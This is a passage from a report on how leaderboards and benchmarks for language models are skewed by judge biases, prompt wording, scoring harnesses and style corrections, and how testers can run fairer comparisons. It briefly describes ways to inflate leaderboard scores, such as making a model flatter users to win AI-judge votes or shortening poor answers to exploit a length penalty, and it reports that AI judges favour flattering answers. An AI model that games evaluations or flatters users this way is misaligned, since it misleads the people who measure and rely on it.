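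On the 80-question MT-bench, the length coefficient β was 0.163 (confidence interval 0.058 to 0.268). That equals about 28 Arena points per unit of length, compared with 41 for Arena's voters in 2025. The two regressions measure length differently, but these results show no sign that length influenced the judge more than it influenced people.

The judge's bias towards models from its own developer was larger, at 0.411, or about 71 points. This estimate is less reliable because, unlike length, a model's developer is the same for all its answers. If a single judge gives every OpenAI model the same bonus, its verdicts look the same as they would if those models were better, and only verdicts from other judges can distinguish the two cases. Katoch and colleagues describe their data as GPT-4's verdicts and give no margin of error for this figure.

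The position effect was −0.165, an advantage for the second answer. The printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the upper bound is probably a misprint for −0.076, because the estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076.

Correcting for the biases changed the order of about one pair of models in ten (Kendall's tau of 0.80 between the two rankings). Length accounts for an unknown part of this change, since the correction covers all the biases at once. The researchers also argue that their method needs fewer comparisons to reach a reliable ranking, but this result comes from simulated tournaments between 30 models.

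### What changes when the judge is replaced

Leaderboards replace their judges as better models appear, and a new judge can have different biases. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline each time.

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
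| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

The order stayed the same under all three judges, but Claude 3 Opus's lead over Mistral Large ranged from 2.0 to 15.1 percentage points. Models with closer scores could easily have changed places. Scores from different judges are also not comparable. Mistral Large scored 45.5% when it was the judge, which would put it above Claude on GPT-4 Turbo's list, even though all three judges ranked Claude higher.

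*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more reliable. It compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2, and included two judges from other developers for reference. Its four datasets contained human preferences or reference labels, so it could measure how often each judge was right.

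No judge was best on all four datasets. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy on two of them. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No other step between neighbouring sizes or releases produced a statistically significant gain after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. On PandaLM, a broader collection, the largest Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest.

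Yang and colleagues measured length bias by adding a fixed string of harmless filler to an answer. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. But the newest MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The study measured accuracy and bias on individual verdicts, so it does not show how many places a new judge would move a model on a leaderboard.

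### Why the estimates of bias differ

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026) shows how much measured bias depends on how it is defined. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They had a language model make the worse answer longer or better formatted, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts lost to length | Correct verdicts lost to formatting |
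| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |

These figures leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

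The next table sets out what each study compared and what it would count as no length bias.

| Study | Answers compared | No bias means | Length bias found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soumik | Same content, with and without padding | No preference | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Answers from different models | Same preference as annotators | −2.0 to +11.3 points |
| Katoch and colleagues | Answers from different models | No effect beyond the models' strengths | 0.163 in log-odds |
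| Yang and colleagues | Answers with and without fixed filler | Filler makes no difference | About 0.13 to 0.547 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A good answer and a worse, lengthened one | Correct verdicts stay correct | 11.2% to 66.0% for the four judges above |

The choice of baseline alone can greatly change a judge's measured length bias. A judge that picks the longer answer 60.2% of the time has a bias of about +0.20 if the baseline is no preference, but zero if the baseline is how often Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators picked the longer answer.

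Judges' biases also vary with the task, as results for models tested in two studies show. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test, but on ordinary answers its preference for length exceeded the annotators' by only 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference for padding, yet its preference for length on ordinary answers exceeded the annotators' by 6.6 points. Claude may dislike filler but value extra detail more than the annotators did. Position bias varied too. Llama 3.3 showed almost none when the two answers were identical, but it clearly favoured the first answer when Mikhailov and colleagues gave it two different ones.

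Even the judge's instructions can change the result. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, Claude's preference for markdown fell from +0.68 to +0.49, while GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26. An estimate of a judge's bias may therefore not carry over to a leaderboard that uses the same judge with a different prompt.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Static benchmarks usually don't use a judge. For open questions, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. For multiple-choice questions, it often checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, rather than what the model writes. Both methods can fail when the wording of the prompt changes the form of the answer. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual program scores answers by the words they share with the key, so "Fifty years" gets half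 marks if the key has "50 years".

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the apparent effect of prompt wording comes from scoring of this kind. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 different wordings and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with an AI judge that compared each answer with the answer key. Under the usual rules, Gemma 2 scored between 25%, the level expected from guessing, and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the wording. With the AI judge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's scores across the 12 wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

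The table shows the average rank correlation between the rankings from different wordings, using the same models for both methods.

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives NarrativeQA's rule-based figure as 0.40 instead. The first four rows cover only four models each, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.8.

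An AI judge is not always necessary. On MATH, the scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the ranking was equally stable with both methods. But better scoring does not remove the whole problem, because the wording of a difficult question can change the answer itself. Three students checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, and the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 wordings for only 52% of the questions.

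An AI judge that checks answers against a key has a narrower task than one that picks the better of two essays, so style has less room to affect its verdicts. On 3,600 answers from the six benchmarks in the study, the students' verdicts closely matched the AI judge's, with an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

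### Questions that depend on the set-up

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) examined which questions cause such changes. A harness is the software that presents the questions and scores the answers. Parupudi tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the scoring method. The harness read the model's written answer in 24 set-ups and compared the probabilities of the options in the other two.

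Gemma 4 31B, the highest-ranked model in the reference set-up, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Mixtral 8x7B ranked 11th in the reference set-up and first in another. Four models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them did so only once each, by one question and by three, which is far too narrow to show that they were better even in those set-ups. The other two shared the remaining 24 first places, typically leading by around 100 questions or more.

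Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model gets it right in some set-ups and wrong in others. On average, fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. On the questions that both models answered consistently, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results and four differed on only one question. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models depends on fragile questions.

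This is less striking than it sounds, because one different result among the 26 makes a question fragile, and almost every question has one. If each of the other 25 set-ups had an independent 5% chance of changing the reference result, 72% of questions would be fragile. For the four pairs that differed on one question, the two models had only 75 to 158 consistent questions in common, or 2% to 4% of the total. If a gap were spread evenly over the whole test, fragile questions would therefore account for about 96% to 98% of it.

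The questions whose results hold across all 26 set-ups are also likely to be very easy or very hard for both models, so they do little to distinguish models. On questions near the limit of a model's ability, a small change can alter the answer. In Parupudi's data, the questions that best distinguished strong models from weak ones were fragile for 96% of models, compared with 85% for all questions.

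Results varied most with the scoring method. With everything else as in the reference set-up, an average of 31% of questions stayed correct across all the scoring methods Parupudi used, compared with 40% across prompt formats and 60% across option orders. These scoring methods are all in common use, but they are not necessarily equally good at detecting what a model knows. When a model scores 88% in one set-up and 31%, close to guessing, in another, the lower score probably reflects the scoring more than the model.

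## Does correcting for length and style make a ranking more accurate?

Correcting for length makes it harder to climb a ranking by padding answers. Nobody has shown that it also makes the ranking a more accurate measure of answer quality. Whether it does depends on why long or formatted answers win, which cannot be determined from the votes alone.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for correction is that presentation is easy to change. A one-sentence instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 40 percentage points, and anyone who dislikes a model's usual length can give it a similar instruction. Some votes for long answers are also probably careless. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a voting leaderboard run by the French government, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

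Length can mislead careful readers as well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so the result applies best to voters who can't check an answer themselves.

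The main argument against correction is that length and layout can be part of what makes an answer good. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but also on right ones, which is the purpose of an explanation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. A longer answer may also contain more correct information. If voters choose answers for these reasons, correcting for length and layout penalises the models that serve them best.

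### One set of votes, two explanations

Suppose models A and B meet in 200 battles.

| Battles | Length of A's answer | A's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | One unit longer than B's | 70 |
| 100 | Same as B's | 50 |

A wins 120 of the 200 battles, or 60%, which is a lead of 70 rating points. The models are tied in battles where their answers are equally long, so style control attributes all of A's extra wins to length and reduces its lead to zero.

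One explanation is that A pads half its answers with filler, and voters mistake length for effort. If so, the models are equally good, and the correction is right.

In the other, half the prompts are problems that take several steps to solve. A writes out every step, while B leaves some out. The extra steps make A's answers longer, and they are also why voters choose them. A really is better on these prompts, so the correction wrongly erases its lead.

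The regression uses only the models' names, the lengths and the winners, which are identical in both cases, so it makes the same adjustment. Padding and useful steps could also each explain some of the extra wins. If padding won A 10 of its 20 extra battles and useful steps won it the other 10, A would deserve 110 wins out of 200, a lead of 35 points.

Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Their correction estimates how often a model would win if length did not affect the verdict. The content of the answer is a confounder because it affects both the answer's length and whether it wins. Nobody has measured content, so the regression's estimate of length's effect includes part of the effect of content.

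When Arena introduced style control, its researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that their analysis was "still observational" and said they looked forward to running randomised trials on the effects of length and markdown. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, mentions no such trial.

### Where the estimate of the length effect comes from

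Suppose A's answers were always 50% longer than B's. The measure Arena uses, the difference in length divided by the total, would then be 0.2 in every battle. If A won 60% of the time, the regression would have one equation for two unknowns:

A's lead in strength + effect of length = 0.405

A could be stronger by 0.405 with no effect of length, or the models could be equally strong with a length effect of 0.405. A could also be weaker by 0.2, with a length effect of 0.605. All three explanations predict the same votes, so more battles would not distinguish between them. Statisticians say the length effect is not identified.

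Adding more models would help only slightly. If three models always wrote 200, 300 and 450 tokens, the measure would be 0.2 between models adjacent in length and 0.385 between the longest and the shortest. Because 0.385 is slightly less than 0.2 + 0.2, the regression could still produce an estimate, but it would depend on the shape of the formula, which was chosen for convenience.

The length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, and estimating the effect of length from that variation removes any advantage the model has on every prompt. In Zilinskas and colleagues' French data, each standard deviation increase in sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning before the regression included each model's strength, and 2.3% higher odds after. Most of the apparent effect came from better models writing longer sentences.

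Including each model's strength doesn't solve the problem in the example above, because A's advantage exists only on some prompts. Models write more when a question needs a longer answer or when they have more information about it, and their answers may also be better on those prompts.

Cutting bad answers to a few characters, as described in the previous section, exploits this weakness by making poor quality and short length coincide. Dubois and colleagues' penalty protects the benchmark against such cheating, but it uses a rule to divide the losses between model strength and answer length, without showing what caused them.

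### Do corrected rankings agree better with other rankings?

The best-known evidence for correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Dubois and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. By Spearman's formula, that means the typical difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

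However, Arena's voters also favoured longer answers, and Arena did not yet correct for that. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and say its users may focus on surface features. A length correction can bring AlpacaEval closer to Arena's ranking even if it goes too far. Suppose an extra unit of length adds 0.6 to a model's log-odds with the AI judge but only 0.2 with Arena's voters. Without correction, AlpacaEval rewards length by 0.4 more than Arena does. Full correction removes the entire 0.6, so AlpacaEval then rewards length by 0.2 less than Arena does, which is a smaller gap. And if Arena's voters are biased towards length, matching Arena perfectly would reproduce their bias.

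A better yardstick would not depend on anyone's preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works on the French leaderboard, compared that leaderboard's rankings with static benchmarks. They used 127,092 votes to rank 116 models in three ways: uncorrected, corrected for formatting, and corrected for formatting, length and language (including vocabulary and sentence structure). The full correction moved 36 models by at least ten places. The table shows each ranking's Spearman correlation with seven benchmarks.

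| Benchmark | Models in common | No correction | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
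| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The formatting correction lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but none of the drops is statistically significant on its own. The seven comparisons also share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from seven separate tests. The results therefore don't show that correction made the ranking worse, but they don't support the idea that it made the ranking better either. Neither version exactly matches Arena's style control, which covers length and formatting but not language.

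One possible reason for the drops is that better models format more. On the French leaderboard, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlates at 0.60 with its uncorrected rating. Removing the effect of formatting may therefore also remove some of the difference in ability. But the ratings come from the same votes, so the correlation could also mean that formatting raised those models' ratings.

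Static benchmarks are also an imperfect way to judge a ranking's accuracy. They test whether a model can solve hard problems, while most people who vote on a leaderboard ask for something else. So a ranking could become a better guide to everyday answers and still agree less with a benchmark like FrontierMath.

The formatting correction slightly improved agreement with Arena's rankings in all four of Zilinskas and colleagues' comparisons, though again not significantly. Whether the correction appears to help therefore depends partly on the measure of accuracy.

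Judging a correction by whether its results look right can be misleading. On the live version of the French leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th, which would look like an improvement to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model. But the same correction moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 5th to 12th, although Pro scores 155 on Epoch's index and Flash scores 140.

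### Why Arena's Search leaderboard is an exception

When Arena returned its Search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores in August 2025, it planned to study how style affects votes on answers that draw on web searches. Its changelog entries up to 26 October 2026 include no results from that study and no return to style control as the default.

Citations in search answers are hard to classify as style or substance, because they can be decorative or let the reader check a claim. LMArena found that voters preferred answers with more citations, and that citing community platforms and technology sites helped a model while citing Wikipedia hurt it. *Search Arena* (2026), based on about 12,000 votes, also found that the number and type of sources influenced votes. Style may have a different effect in search because longer answers may report more of what the model found, but LMArena has not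 given this explanation.

Arena applies its May 2026 corrections to the Search leaderboard. These adjust for the advantages held by answers shown on the left and by models from the same company as the earlier model. Both advantages come from the situation in which an answer appears, so correcting for them is much less likely to remove something useful than correcting for a property of the answer itself.

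### Experiments that keep the content fixed

The direct way to separate style from content is to change only an answer's style, then see whether people still prefer that answer. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, but the model tends to change other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for unintended changes made when a model rewrites an answer. The model rewrites each answer twice, first to change the feature being studied and then to change it back, and the two rewrites are compared. One test checked whether starting a film review with a vowel affected its score, which it should not. One review was full of typos and scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Restoring the original opening left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest an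 effect of 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero.

The scores came from reward models, which are AI systems that grade another model's answers during its training. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. This confirms that such comparisons can attribute the effect of quality to length. Arena's regression is less crude because it accounts for each model's overall strength, and Arena's voters may behave differently from reward models.

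Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and also collected human judgments. They had GPT-4o change one of five features of an answer: its length, its use of lists, its jargon, its flattery of the user or its vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three people per pair. The questions for the first three features came from Arena.

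People preferred lists even when the content was the same. According to the paper, AI models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often as people did. AI judges differed from people more on length than on lists.

The researchers then trained the reward models to stop favouring each feature. This resembles a style correction, and comparing the results with the human verdicts shows whether it helped. The table shows how much the reward models' disagreement with people changed.

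| Feature trained against | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Training against vagueness and jargon clearly brought the reward models closer to human preferences. Training against lists moved them slightly further away, because they had not favoured lists more than people did. The last three changes are small for a test with 100 pairs per feature, so their direction is uncertain.

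Soumik's two readers, by contrast, showed little preference for markdown over plain prose. One chose markdown in 63% of the pairs and the other in 50%. The two studies tested different things, since Soumik's versions also had headers and bold text, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-sentence questions.

Neither study reproduces the conditions on a voting leaderboard. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their participants, told them to pay close attention to content and formatting, and made them justify each choice, whereas an Arena visitor can vote after a glance. Their study also did not always hold content constant. In the paper's example of lengthening, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol.

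Voters on the French leaderboard may rely more on formatting when they have little else to judge by. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single prompt, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. People chose whether to continue, so other differences between the single-prompt and longer conversations could explain the gap.

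Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that lists win votes, not whether they make answers better. Researchers would also have to test whether readers of the list version understand more, find what they need faster or make fewer mistakes. If they do, a correction that removes the lists' advantage makes the ranking less accurate, even though both versions use the same words.

### What developers can still gain

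The case of Llama 4 Maverick suggested that developers can still gain from features that a correction leaves out. The French votes suggest that varied vocabulary, which Arena doesn't count, is one such feature. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in each stretch of 50. The table shows how strongly this and two features that Arena does count were associated with winning, in a regression that included all three.

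| Feature | Higher odds of winning per standard deviation | Equivalent in rating points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 18 |
| Length | 8.3% | 14 |

Training a model to use more varied words might not win it more votes, because varied vocabulary may just be a sign of specific, well-informed answers, which swapping in synonyms would not produce.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, AI judges preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A length-controlled win rate does not correct for this preference, so a developer could raise a model's score on a leaderboard with an AI judge by making the model agree with users more.

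Adding more features to the regression would close some of these openings, but each one can also take away credit for good answers. In the French data, correcting for formatting alone lowered the correlation with Epoch's index by 0.014, while the full correction lowered it by 0.081, a drop just short of statistical significance.

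## How can a comparison be run so that these factors do not decide it?

The tester should choose the prompts, the settings and the number of battles before seeing any results, then test all the models side by side over the same days. This prevents most accidental advantages but does not settle how much length or formatting should count, so the results should include rankings with and without style control.

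The steps below are in the order a tester would carry them out. Most apply to static benchmarks as well as battles.

### Fix the prompt mix

Testers should set the share of prompts in each language, subject and difficulty level before they see any results, and should match those shares to what the models will be used for. If they set the shares afterward, they can pick ones that put a particular model first.

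A comparison should also control for the wording of the prompts. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on three benchmarks, using many wordings of the same questions. The models' scores often overlapped so much that a tester could pick a wording to support a particular ranking. The paper recommends averaging scores over several random wordings. To estimate how many are needed, it runs a cheap model on 100 wordings and finds the smallest number whose average falls within one percentage point of the result for all 100 at least 90% of the time. That number differed between models and benchmarks, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

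Lee (2026) proves in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that concentrating battles on the prompts where two models differ most brings no substantial gain when a preference is spread evenly over many kinds of prompts, which Lee found to be the usual case on Arena. Lee also recommends curated prompts, such as those of MT-bench, when votes are scarce, because they should produce clearer preferences. Lee's own figures don't show clearer preferences on MT-bench. The median pair of models was 28.5 percentage points from an even split there and 32.1 points on Arena, though the two datasets cover different models.

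### Decide how many battles to collect

With too few battles, a real lead will look like a tie. A tester who checks the results every day and stops as soon as one model is clearly ahead will declare too many winners. Testers can prevent both mistakes by setting the number of battles in advance.

If the stronger model wins a share of 0.5 + δ, the number of direct battles needed is about

n = (1.96 + z)² / (4δ²)

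The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and z depends on how certain the tester wants to be of detecting the lead. A 10-point lead means a 51.44% win rate, so δ is 0.0144. With z = 0, n is about 4,600, the number given earlier for an interval that just excludes a tie. But the observed win rate will fall below the true one by chance about half the time, and the tester will then miss the lead. For an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), z is 0.84 and n is about 9,500. For 90% power, z is 1.28.

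| True lead (rating points) | Interval just excludes a tie | 80% power | 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 18,600 | 37,900 | 50,700 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 190 | 380 | 510 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 130 |

The table assumes that every battle has a winner. If 30% end in ties, the number of battles needed depends on how the scores treat ties. If the 10-point lead comes from scores that leave ties out, the tester needs 9,500 battles with a winner, or about 13,500 in all. If it comes from scores that count a tie as half a win, as Arena's do, about 6,600 in all are enough, because a 10-point lead then means that the higher-scoring model wins 52.1% of the battles that have a winner, instead of 51.4%.

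Lee discards ties and reports that other ways of counting them shrink the margins and raise the number of votes needed. But counting ties as half a win also makes the results less variable. A comparison that bases its confidence interval on the actual spread of the votes therefore needs about the same total number of battles whether it discards ties or counts them as half a win.

Indirect comparisons need far more battles than direct ones. If A and B never meet but both play C, the estimated gap between them includes the error from both results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lead, each model needs about 19,000 battles against C, or 38,000 in total, assuming all three are about equally strong. Models on a large leaderboard are in a similar position because most of their battles are against other opponents. To detect the same lead, each would need a margin of error of about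 ±5 points. The two models with that margin in the November top ten had 22,920 and 28,856 votes. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, although it typically collects more. At 1,000 votes, the margin would be about ±22 points, nearly as large as the range of scores in the top ten.

On a static benchmark, giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated this number for 40 pairs of models and found that accounting for the shared questions typically reduced it by a factor of 2.15. A common shortcut underestimates this number. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

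Related questions make it harder to tell models apart, because a model that is good at chemistry will get many chemistry questions right together. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When Kotawala allowed for similar results within each subject, the number rose to six.

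The number of votes to collect should be based on the smallest lead that would matter to the user. Lee suggests instead estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the full comparison is then planned for 731 votes. But the margin of error on those 50 votes is ±14 percentage points, so the true lead could be much smaller, or the other model could be ahead.

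### Record what was tested

For each model, the tester should record the snapshot, the endpoint and the company hosting it, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on answer length, along with the date and time of every request. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a later change in the ranking comes from the model or from the way it was run.

Epoch AI describes in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter how much some of these choices matter.

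| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| OpenAI's newer programming interface instead of the older standard | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3%, according to OpenAI |
| MiniMax's own interface instead of the same standard | tau-bench | 23 percentage points, according to MiniMax |
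| Prompt wording and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss scored 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain |

The hosting company also affects results, especially for open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several of them through different hosts and found cut-off answers, empty answers and lower length limits than advertised. One host did not receive the reasoning setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

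The record should also include how failed requests were scored. Epoch counted them as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally fixes the errors before publishing scores. A model on an overloaded endpoint would score much lower under the first policy than under the second.

Arena sometimes lists the same model separately for each host, as it did with the image generator Seedream 4 in September 2025. It also removes the rare battles between two endpoints of the same model. A tester could collect such battles on purpose, since each endpoint should win half of them if both work equally well.

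### Test the models in interleaved order

If one model is tested in the first week and another in the second, anything that changes between the weeks can look like a difference between the models. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems*, a 2010 work on testing software set-ups, gives the example of a network card that slowly fails during an experiment. If all the trials with one setting come first, the effects of the failing card are wrongly attributed to the other setting.

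Suppose model A would normally score 70% and model B 68%, but a fault in the tester's software lowers every model's score by 5 points in the second week.

| Order of testing | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 70% | 63% |
| B first, then A | 65% | 68% |
| Both in both weeks | 67.5% | 65.5% |

Interleaving keeps the true gap of 2 points. The tester sends one prompt to all the models within a few minutes, in random order, then does the same with the next prompt in a new random order. Tests of cloud computers use the same approach. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) cites research showing that the order of trials can change an experiment's conclusions and proposing random ordering as the remedy. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of the Performance Variability of Virtual Machines* (2023) describes a round of tests run every hour, with the order reshuffled for each trial.

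Tschisgale and Wulff recommend running tests at evenly spaced times over at least one full week, at least daily and ideally hourly, with several repeats each time. The evidence for a daily rhythm is too weak to justify many extra requests. But spreading the planned requests over a week or two requires no extra ones, and it also reduces the effect of a fault that lasts a day.

Interleaving does not cancel a fault that affects only one provider. If the software fault above had been on B's endpoint alone, B would have scored 65.5% and A 70%, but the dated records would show B's results falling in the second week while A's stayed level. A tester who adds a new model months later should also rerun some of the old models at the same time instead of reusing their scores.

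### Repeat probe questions during collection

A tester can send the same question repeatedly during a test to check whether the model's answers change. These questions, called probes, can reveal that an endpoint has changed partway through, in which case a single score would combine results from two different systems.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) describes an audit of 12 AI essay graders, completed in August 2026. The graders scored 2,377 Portuguese and English essays. Sunkavalli also had every grader score 12 other essays as probes, in three sweeps at temperature 0. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 returned no scores for the 12 probes. The hosting company had restricted access to the model because it was an older version, so the audit has no English scores from it.

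Ordinary requests would also have revealed that problem. The probes gave little assurance about Sonnet 4's earlier scores, because its only completed sweep took place 2.8 minutes before its last Portuguese essay. Without an earlier sweep for comparison, nobody can tell from the probes whether the model had changed before then.

Twelve essays are also too few to detect small changes. Sunkavalli used scores from known versions of the graders to calculate how many essays it would take to detect an upgrade. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five upgrades, which had moved the average score by 45 to 133 points out of 1,000. The fifth moved it by 19 points and needed about 100 essays. By the same kind of calculation, a shift would have to be at least about 40 points for 12 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

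Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of Anthropic's 2025 faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and went undetected for weeks. If requests are affected independently, 12 probes have an 88% chance of including at least one affected request at the 16% rate, but only an 11% chance at a 1% rate. The affected answer must also be noticeably different for the fault to be detected. Probes will miss a fault that starts and ends between two sweeps, and essay probes may not reveal that a model has become worse at programming.

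Cheaper checks can be run more often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. Each check sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. The checks found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, a two-week test of ten endpoints has a 28% chance of including at least one change. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the rate varied widely between providers.

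The researchers found no change in the GPT-4o snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff had tested. This doesn't rule out a daily rhythm, which would average out because the method compares one full day with the next. The method also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large gateway provided. The 2026 method works without them by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model can affect which one appears.

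These one-token probes show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are better or worse. When a probe signals a change, the tester should rerun a larger set of quality probes and report the results from before and after the change separately.

### Remove votes that do not measure quality

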